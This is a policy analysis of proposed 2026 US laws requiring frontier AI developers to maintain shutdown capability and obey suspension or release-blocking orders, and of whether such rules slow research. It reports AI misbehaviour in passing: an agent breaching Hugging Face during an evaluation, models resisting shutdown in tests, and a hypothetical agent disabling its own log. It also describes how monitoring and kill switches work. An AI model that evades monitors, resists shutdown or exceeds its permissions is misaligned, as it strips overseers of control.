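# Shutdown and suspension mandates for frontier AI: can rules on finished models work without slowing development?

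## The stages of a frontier model and the rules that can apply at each

Shutdown and suspension mandates are laws or proposed laws that require the developer of a frontier model to be able to switch it off, and to take it out of service when a government orders it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and legislators usually define them by the computing power or money used to train them. Safety tests before release and incident reporting belong to the same group of rules, called post-development obligations, which apply to a trained model but not to its training. Whether such an obligation slows research depends a good deal on when in the model's life it starts to apply.

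### From the first experiments to withdrawal

Work on a new model starts with research. Engineers train many small models to compare ideas about design, data and training methods, and keep what works. The scarce input is compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Lawmakers measure it in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Experiments use compute, and so do the AI agents that now do part of the research, so a rule can apply at this stage by capping research compute. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 27, a bill of December 2026, would limit the percentage of its compute that a very large developer may spend on frontier research and development. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now.

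The main training run comes next. For weeks or months, thousands of chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a copy of the model. The rule that fits this stage is a moratorium, such as the six-month halt to the largest training runs that an open letter proposed in 2023. Laws that don't restrict training still usually use the size of the training run to determine which models they cover. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier developers, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations.

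Developers then train the model on smaller, more selective material. Fine-tuning, for example, teaches it to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used in this training to the total. Developers can keep training a model even after release, so a law has to define when the model is finished. SB 27 uses the time when the developer last changed the weights. A duty to report changes suits this stage. The FRONTIER Act would require a new disclosure after a substantial modification, such as enabling a new fine-tuning capability.

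Testing overlaps with all of these stages. Evaluators measure whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and red teams, testers who act as attackers, try to provoke harmful behaviour. Rules at this stage can require developers to assess risk. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish how they set risk thresholds, check each model against them, and then decide whether to release the model or use it themselves. To count as catastrophic under the Act, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

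Companies often use a new model internally before any customer sees it. Employees use it to write code, analyse experiments and help build its successor, even if the company never releases it. The rule for internal use is a waiting period called the R&D deployment lag. During the lag in SB 27, as Lifland and colleagues describe it, a very large developer could train, evaluate and sell access to the new model, and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Customers could therefore use the model before the developer's own researchers could, which reverses the usual order.

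Release, or deployment, is the step at which people outside the company get the model. Most leading US developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can copy and run and no one can recall. A release gate is a test or approval that the finished model must pass before release. Gates vary a lot in strength. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model anyway if the agency misses its deadline. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a stronger gate in June 2026. According to saanyaojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, his proposal would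 let the government block or revoke the deployment of a model that fails its tests.

Once the model is in operation, chips run its weights on each user's input to produce an output, a process called inference. A developer that controls the chips can stop inference, slow it down or shut out a single account. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another pending bill, would turn that ability into a legal duty.

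The last stage is withdrawal. Developers retire old models voluntarily, but a suspension order can force them to withdraw a model, as a federal directive did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Withdrawal ends access to a model but does not delete its weights, so the model can return to service. The Kill Switch bill would require a developer under an emergency order to preserve the weights.

### Three families of rule

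For the speed of development, the important difference between these rules is what a developer may still do while they apply. A research restriction prohibits certain training runs, experiments or uses of AI in AI research, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the result. A release gate lets the developer continue research but holds back the product. Duties on models in operation, chiefly to maintain shutdown capability and obey suspension orders, let the developer both do research and sell its models until something goes wrong.

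When a rule takes effect does not determine which family it belongs to. The R&D deployment lag is a research restriction even though it applies to a trained model, because its only purpose is to keep that model out of research for a while.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, defines "development" as everything a developer does with a model before deployment, including evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy (quoted in Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Under that definition, a rule that sets conditions for releasing a fully trained model counts as regulating development. This matters because the draft would override state laws on model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that it could therefore conflict with some of the testing requirements that California legislators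 now propose.

### The claim, and two opposite objections

The case for imposing legal duties only on finished models is that society gains control without slowing research. Sponsors of the 2026 bills say something similar. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," said Rep. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsors the Kill Switch bill, in a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He added that people must keep the capability to control what they build. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan on the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Erin Houchin said, "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites". Both remarks are weaker than the claim that research would keep its pace, because a rule can be compatible with progress and still slow it.

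The claim contains two questions, and evidence on one does not answer the other. The first is whether such rules control the risk, which depends on whether they apply to the models and uses that could do harm, and apply in time. The second is whether they leave the speed of development unchanged. Speed here has to mean the rate at which developers make their models more capable, not the rate at which the public receives new ones, because a release gate that works will sometimes delay releases on purpose.

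The two halves also conflict, because a law that does not cover internal use leaves research free but cannot address a danger that arises during internal use or testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed one such case, in which an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

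Critics attack the claim from opposite sides. Some think the rules are too burdensome. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns against heavy-handed regulation and wants light-touch rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a similar approach in the Trump administration's policy, which aims to remove obstacles to innovation so that the United States wins the AI race, particularly against China. Critics also worry that rules on finished models would divert staff and money to compliance, delay revenue, and let rivals under looser rules gain ground.

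Others think that rules on finished models come too late. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend). He also says the US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown cannot provide enough time. If he is right, an off switch for released models leaves most of the problem unsolved.

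Amodei's position is between the camps. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

The dispute is only partly about facts. Proof that shutdown duties have no effect on the speed of research would remove a large part of the objection for Londono's side, but for Lifland it would confirm that the duties miss the point, because he wants slower research.

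### History: from the 2023 pause letter to the bills of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Amodei still considers the letter premature. In September 2026 he argued that the models of early 2023 could not act as coherent agents, deceive, manipulate or run cyberattacks (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

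Licensing was the other large proposal of 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. The family such a licence belongs to depends on when the developer needs it. A licence required before training restricts research, while one required only before release is a gate.

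Congress adopted neither idea. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that contained a shutdown duty. In 2025 the states turned to transparency laws, which mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly analysis describes the first of these laws, SB 53, as "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047. In a study that runs to June 2026, CSIS concluded that the kill switch had lost support, because none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one.

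That verdict was outdated within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly explored a government review of such models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. On June 12 it used export controls against Anthropic's models, a step that Bullock calls a "de facto licensing regime". On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Moran and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the Kill Switch bill, reviving the shutdown duty, this time at the federal level.

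Proposals to restrict research also returned on December 7, 2026, when California legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). SB 27, with its compute cap and deployment lag, was introduced the same day. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, though he writes in *RTFB* (2026) that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI systems that improve themselves could be less than a year away.

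### Where US federal law stands

As of early December 2026, Congress had introduced many frontier AI bills but enacted none that imposes a shutdown duty, release gate or research restriction. In September, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The Kill Switch bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Trahan sponsors the FRONTIER Act with Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. She published an outline of a revised version on November 19, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

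Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants his passed before that date. Democrats are set to hold both chambers in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which improves the prospects of stricter rules, though any such law would still have to survive a presidential veto. Meanwhile, the federal government relies on voluntary testing agreements between CAISI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and on general powers such as export controls, which Congress did not design for frontier models.

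## A duty to be able to shut a model down

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to require that developers keep the ability to stop their models, and would let DHS order them to use it in an emergency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects computer networks and essential services, would write the detailed rules, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA would have 90 days from enactment to issue binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so developers could be bound by the rules three months before the standards are published.

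The Senate has its own bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. In September 2026 Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent to advance it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the request, as Touchberry (2026) recounts in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Any senator can do this, so Paul's objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

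### Which companies the Act covers

The Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it meets conditions on the model's cost, the revenue from the model and how customers access it. Developing the model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for one advanced chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for about twelve weeks. The bill uses the "prevailing" market price but doesn't say on what date to measure it. If rental prices halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and the Act might no longer cover the model.

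The revenue condition is at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. If "such technology" means the individual model, the Act could not cover a model released in June 2027 until January 2028, because the model had no revenue in 2026. The Act would therefore miss its first months in public use, when outsiders know least about it. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, the previous year's sales of older models would bring the new one under the Act on its first day. CISA must update the definitions every year and could clarify which meaning applies.

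Finally, the company must operate the model, or a product that contains it, and offer it to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. A software company that builds on someone else's model can therefore fall under the Act. The Act does not cover companies that provide a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece against the bill, calls revenue and computing power poor proxies for how dangerous a rogue agent is. They are, but both are easier to check than danger. The bill also directs CISA to consider what a model can do when updating the definitions, which would let the agency correct for a bad proxy, but the piece objects to that discretion too. Congress can write fixed numbers into the law or let an agency judge the risk, and it is hard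 to see how it could avoid both objections.

### The four capabilities and the ladder

The rules would require each covered company to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not specify how shutting down differs from stopping inference. Presumably, stopping inference can leave the model loaded and ready to resume, while a shutdown takes the whole system out of service, including its tools and scheduled tasks.

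The bill requires a developer to have shutdown and suspension capabilities, but not to use them on its own initiative. For example, the developer must be able to suspend an account that DHS identifies as a risk, but the clause that creates this capability does not require it to do so just because DHS has identified the account. The developer must act only under an emergency order.

The bill also describes graduated measures, milder than a full shutdown, for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. A developer could slow the model's output, limit who can use it, give it fewer chips, or disable a single capability, such as web browsing. The developer could also suspend the model, or move customers who depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. CISA has to consider requiring these measures but doesn't have to adopt them, so a final rule could contain only the four basic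 capabilities.

### What counts as an incident

Both the reporting duty and the emergency power depend on the term "covered incident". The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
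- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second requires a minimum amount of harm. The definition of loss of control is so broad that, read literally, it could include an agent that ignores an instruction and finishes a slightly different task without harming anyone. A cautious legal department would report many small failures. But the bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing, so it is doubtful that the Act would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

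The Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is slow compared with similar bills. Moran's own AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days, according to an op-ed that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would also exempt the non-public information in these reports from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never learn how often incidents occur.

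DHS can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so a credible risk is not enough. This condition is stricter than the ladder's. Some supporters describe a broader power. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The release also presents the bill as an answer to the government's June action against Anthropic's models. But Roll Call notes that this action followed a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A newly discovered weakness that has not yet led to harm or loss of control is probably not a covered incident, so DHS could not issue an order because of it.

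### One order, followed through

Suppose the Act has passed and its rules are in force. On Tuesday, June 1, 2027, a covered developer learns that an agent running on its model to buy stock for a pharmacy chain has switched off its own action log and kept placing orders that nobody requested. Nobody is hurt and the losses are small, but the event still counts as loss of control because the agent subverted a monitoring mechanism in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it.

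The developer may wait until June 16 to report. DHS then consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. At noon on Thursday, June 17, DHS orders the developer to stop the model for all customers. The developer must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and the telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did), notify users where it can, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. CISA checks compliance through an audit, data or a visit, and DHS sends Congress a report.

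If the developer thinks the order is excessive, it has 48 hours, until noon on Saturday, June 19, to petition DHS to reconsider. The petition does not pause the order. DHS has five days to answer, so if the developer files at the last moment, DHS has until noon on June 24. If DHS does not reply by then, the petition counts as denied under the law. The model may therefore be offline for a full week before the developer gets an answer, which may come without reasons.

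The developer can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, until August 16, 60 days after the order. The bill does not require it to petition DHS first. Federal appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill does not remove that power. The larger gap is that the bill sets no maximum duration for an order and no test for lifting one. DHS must choose action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and a developer that has fixed the fault would have to rely on that phrase to argue for lifting the order.

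A developer that refuses to comply faces a maximum penalty of $20 million a day, or $140 million for a week. That is 28 percent of the $500 million in yearly revenue that brings a company under the Act, and after 25 days the penalties would reach the full $500 million. A developer that earns exactly $500 million a year from the model would lose about $9.6 million in sales from a week offline, so complying is far cheaper.

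The largest developers, however, could lose more in gross sales by obeying than they would pay in penalties by refusing. This would happen if the model brought in more than $7.3 billion a year, which is what a penalty of $20 million a day adds up to. DHS can impose the penalty only after notice and a hearing, and it must weigh good faith and other factors that could reduce it. The stronger threat to such a company is probably another clause, which lets DHS refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the law.

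Failing to maintain the shutdown capability carries a smaller penalty, at most $2 million a day or $14 million a week. The bill also waives the penalty for a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a fault found in a drill, but the clause makes no exception for emergencies. A developer whose switch failed on the day of an order could argue that it also had 30 days to repair the switch without penalty.

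### What a working switch consists of

Scribner (2026) points out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that no single plug turns off a large AI system, because it runs across many computers. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable, but he thinks a global one would be almost impossible. A law that covers hosted models needs something in between, a reliable way to stop every copy that the developer or its partners run.

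A popular model runs as many identical copies, each on its own group of chips, in several data centres. A gateway receives customers' requests, checks their access keys and forwards each request to a free copy. Closing the gateway keeps users out within seconds, but an agent that is already working may continue, and programs it has started elsewhere may keep running after it stops. Operators therefore also have to end the running processes and cancel the passwords and keys that agents hold for other systems. Commercial tools already do part of this. Scribner reports that MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells one that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account and block the credentials involved.

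Copies run by cloud partners are harder to shut down. Several developers sell their models partly through cloud companies, which run them in their own data centres and may hold the controls. The developer then needs an accurate list of where every copy runs, and a contract and technical connection that let it stop copies on machines it does not own. A cloud company that earns $500 million a year from the model could fall under the Act itself, but one that earns less would have to shut the model down only if its contract required it.

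Providing a backup for users who depend on the model also takes preparation. If CISA requires a move to an earlier version, the developer has to keep that version working and hold enough chips in reserve to serve customers who all switch at once. Software written for the newer model may also fail with the older one, so customers would have to test the switch in advance.

The duty to preserve evidence rules out some crude shutdown methods, such as cutting the power. That stops a model quickly but erases anything held only in working memory, which may include records that investigators need. A better procedure saves the logs while shutting down the model's copies. The weights are easier to keep because developers store them on disk, but they need protection from theft for as long as the order lasts.

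Someone also has to notice the problem and decide to act. Scribner describes how OpenAI revised its procedure after the Hugging Face break-in. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. This procedure works in minutes, whereas a DHS order could arrive weeks after the event. Once a dangerous agent is active, most of the protection comes from the developer's own switch. A DHS order matters mainly when the developer is unwilling to use that switch. Vermeer considers that likely, because a company loses money and ground to competitors when it shuts a model down. He told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch".

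A switch also works only on copies that its owner controls. Some advanced models have tried to avoid being shut down in controlled tests, according to a Future of Life Institute statement in the release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, so the controls should be out of the model's reach. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN that a kill switch will not work in the long run, as The News International reported in *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). His warning is about future systems that might outmanoeuvre their operators, so a tested switch still makes sense for today's hosted models, but it may not be a lasting solution.

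### What the Act requires of research

In normal times the Act requires very little of researchers. It does not limit training runs, experiments or the use of a model to design its successor. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties. On that reading, a developer could train a model and use it internally for a year without having any duties for it under the Act. Compliance would take up the time of the engineers who run the service and require holding chips in reserve, some of which could otherwise have run experiments.

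An emergency order is different because the power to stop inference has no exception for the developer's own staff. If researchers rely on the same model that customers use, an order to stop all inference would cut off their access too while it lasted. DHS could avoid this by stopping only outside access, and the requirement of proportionate action might oblige it to. The Act's effect on research therefore depends on how often DHS issues orders and how broad they are.

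### SB 1047 and shutdown before training

A shutdown duty can apply before a model is finished. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required a developer to implement the capability for a prompt "full shutdown" before training a covered model. A full shutdown included stopping the training itself, as well as the finished model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

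This made shutdown capability a condition of research, though not a heavy one. Developers of large models already have most of the capability, because engineers routinely interrupt training runs and resume them from saved copies of the weights. It would have taken more work to meet the requirements for cybersecurity protections and a written safety protocol, which also applied before training. The protocol had to describe in detail when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. A separate clause barred any use of the trained model beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. That would have covered internal research use, which the Kill Switch Act mostly does not regulate.

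SB 1047 was also more specific in places where the federal bill is vague. It valued computing power at prices from the start of training, so a later fall in prices could not have taken a model out of the law's scope. It required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate a model, which would have solved part of the problem with cloud partners. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a fifth of the time the Kill Switch Act allows.

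Under the California bill, SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to sue for an injunction, whereas the Kill Switch Act would give DHS a fast emergency power. That makes the Kill Switch Act's order stronger, although SB 1047's duty would have begun earlier. Whether a shutdown mandate affects research depends on when the duty begins and what has to stop.

### The arguments for and against

The sponsors mainly argue that the government already shuts models down and should have proper rules for doing so. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", and his office's release describes the use of an export law against Anthropic's models in June as awkward. Alan Rozenshtein made a similar criticism in the legal publication Lawfare. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier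 AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

The Kill Switch Act would name a decision-maker, set deadlines and provide a route to court, which is an improvement on improvised orders. It wouldn't replace export controls, however, so the government could still use them when the new power didn't fit. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill specifies who decides, but its definition of loss of control is so broad that it largely leaves DHS to determine when a shutdown is justified.

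Moran makes the more modest case that human control of AI is a matter for "achievable policy". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can stop their own systems. A company may not need a law to be able to switch off its own servers, but closing one gateway is much less than carrying out a tested shutdown procedure that covers partners, running agents and evidence. A company under pressure to sell may put off building such a procedure.

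Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, makes the strongest claim about speed. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, arguing that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will ship sooner, enter riskier markets and win customers from competitors. This is plausible for sales to banks or hospitals, which want assurance before they hand work to an agent. Beall offers no measurements, and his argument concerns the spread of products rather than the pace of research. If he is right about the commercial advantage, developers have a reason to build good monitoring and shutdown controls without a law, and the mandate would mainly affect those who neglect them.

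The op-ed that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted likewise says federal action will not keep companies from innovating. Yet it also says the Kill Switch Act and its companion bills share the idea that AI companies need to slow down their race. Supporters evidently disagree on whether the Act should affect the speed of development.

The main security objection is that attackers could target the switch itself. CyberScoop compares the Act to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. On this view, a mandatory kill switch is another deliberate weakness, and attackers who gained control of it could disable AI systems that banks, power grids and water utilities depend on.

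The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks, and CyberScoop concedes part of the difference. The Clipper Chip endangered the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch endangers the availability of a service. More importantly, the Clipper Chip gave the government access to messages that it would not otherwise have had. Companies that host models can already turn them off, and under the Act DHS would order them to do so rather than hold a key of its own.

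Part of the objection still holds, because a procedure that stops every copy at once, across all partners, is more valuable to an attacker than a collection of local controls. Developers can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve a shutdown, keeping the controls on a separate network and shutting regions down in stages, although each precaution slows the shutdown in a real emergency. The bill does not require anyone to secure the procedure against misuse, and its standards for shutting a model down are voluntary. An amendment could fix that fairly easily.

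The risk depends a good deal on the design. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, described to Hall a data-centre chip that would stop working unless it received a regular message from the authorities. Such a chip fails safe if an AI system escapes control, but an attacker who blocked the message could stop every machine that depended on it. The security objection is much stronger against this kind of hardware than against a switch that a company's own staff operate, and the Kill Switch Act does not require such hardware.

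Sudden loss of service is a problem even if no attacker is involved. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that rely on a single model. A hospital or utility could lose a system while using it because of an incident at an unrelated customer. The bill addresses this by providing milder measures and requiring CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But the section on emergency orders does not repeat that requirement, and it requires notice to users only "to the extent practicable". SB 1047 addressed the problem more directly by requiring developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when carrying out a shutdown.

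An organisation that cannot survive the loss of one AI model is in danger with or without the Act, because models also go down through ordinary faults and cyberattacks. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience over a kill switch. Resilience would also make a switch safe to use. If essential services had working fallbacks, DHS could stop a dangerous model without causing a second emergency, and developers would have less reason to hesitate. The bill makes the backup step of the ladder optional, and it would have to be mandatory to ensure those fallbacks exist.

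## Government power to block or suspend a model

A shutdown duty requires a developer to be able to switch its model off, but it does not settle who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long, or whether the government may block a release. The proposals of 2026 range from voluntary tests to letting the Secretary of Commerce halt a training run.

### Release gates

Federal testing before release is currently voluntary. Under the executive order of June 2, 2026, a developer can submit a model for government testing before customers get it, and CAISI has testing agreements with five leading developers. No law makes a company wait for the results, so the company decides how long testing can last. A model that does badly can still go on sale, and officials who want to stop it need authority under another law. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to restrict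 two Anthropic models.

A law can require testing before release without giving the government a veto. In the framework described earlier, CAISI must test a model, but the developer may release it if CAISI misses the deadline. The deadline helps the developer by limiting the delay, but an understaffed agency could let dangerous models through by being slow. A bad test result would warn officials in time to act, if another law lets them.

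The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require outside assessments of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department would examine the developer's models and the company itself, including its governance, its monitoring and its response to the risks it finds, and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would have to describe its corrections within 14 days of receiving the report, and the evaluator would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether they are adequate. Commerce would receive the results within 30 days of the report. An evaluator could not stop a model, but would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

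A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn would also have outside evaluators grade the most powerful models every 180 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). A model launched just after an assessment could serve customers for almost six months before the next one, unless the law also required a check at launch. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the evaluators would come from a Commerce Department registry and that developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

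Evaluators paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that under Anthropic's draft they can certify themselves and need not meet any standards. He quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act addresses this with licences, which evaluators lose if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. But the Act also shields licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence is the main risk for a careless evaluator.

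In an essay of June 10, Amodei proposed giving the government a veto over AI models. He thought the early policy steps were good but at least a year behind the technology. Under his plan, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test each model in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. A government agency could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw one already in use.

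Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects aircraft designs before they may carry passengers. The comparison supports a veto but also suggests that review could be too slow, since certifying a new airliner takes years and few frontier models stay at the frontier for even one. Aviation inspectors also work from detailed engineering standards, developed over decades in response to accidents. An AI agency would have to write its standards while the models changed. Under Anthropic's later draft, Hashim notes, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

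Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

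Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes a comment that makes the usual objection to a veto, which is that mandatory approval would delay releases, make it harder for new companies to enter the market and shift power from innovators to regulators. The delay is deliberate, but an approval requirement that applies only to release makes customers wait without holding up the developer's researchers.

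### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

A release gate affects every covered model, including the safe ones. The emergency power in Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act places no burden on a developer until the government uses it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The harm threshold is the one described earlier: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving someone help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person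 did it.

The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" but does not quantify how likely or how near the harm must be. It still lets the Secretary act on a risk, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have already occurred.

The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or argue its case beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can be narrow, such as a ban on a single use, an exclusion of one group of users, or a restriction that applies only while a particular safeguard is missing. It must state the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger.

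The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. An early request can therefore shorten the order. If the developer applies on the day it receives the order, it gets a decision by day 30 and the order ends by day 37. If it waits until day 10, the decision may not come until day 40 and the order can run for the full 45 days. The Secretary cannot then issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

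The Secretary decides the outcome of the hearing and may choose the officer who conducts it, so the hearing is not independent. But the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase. US procurement rules use it for suspending government contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read it the same way, the Secretary would need much less than proof that a disaster was likely.

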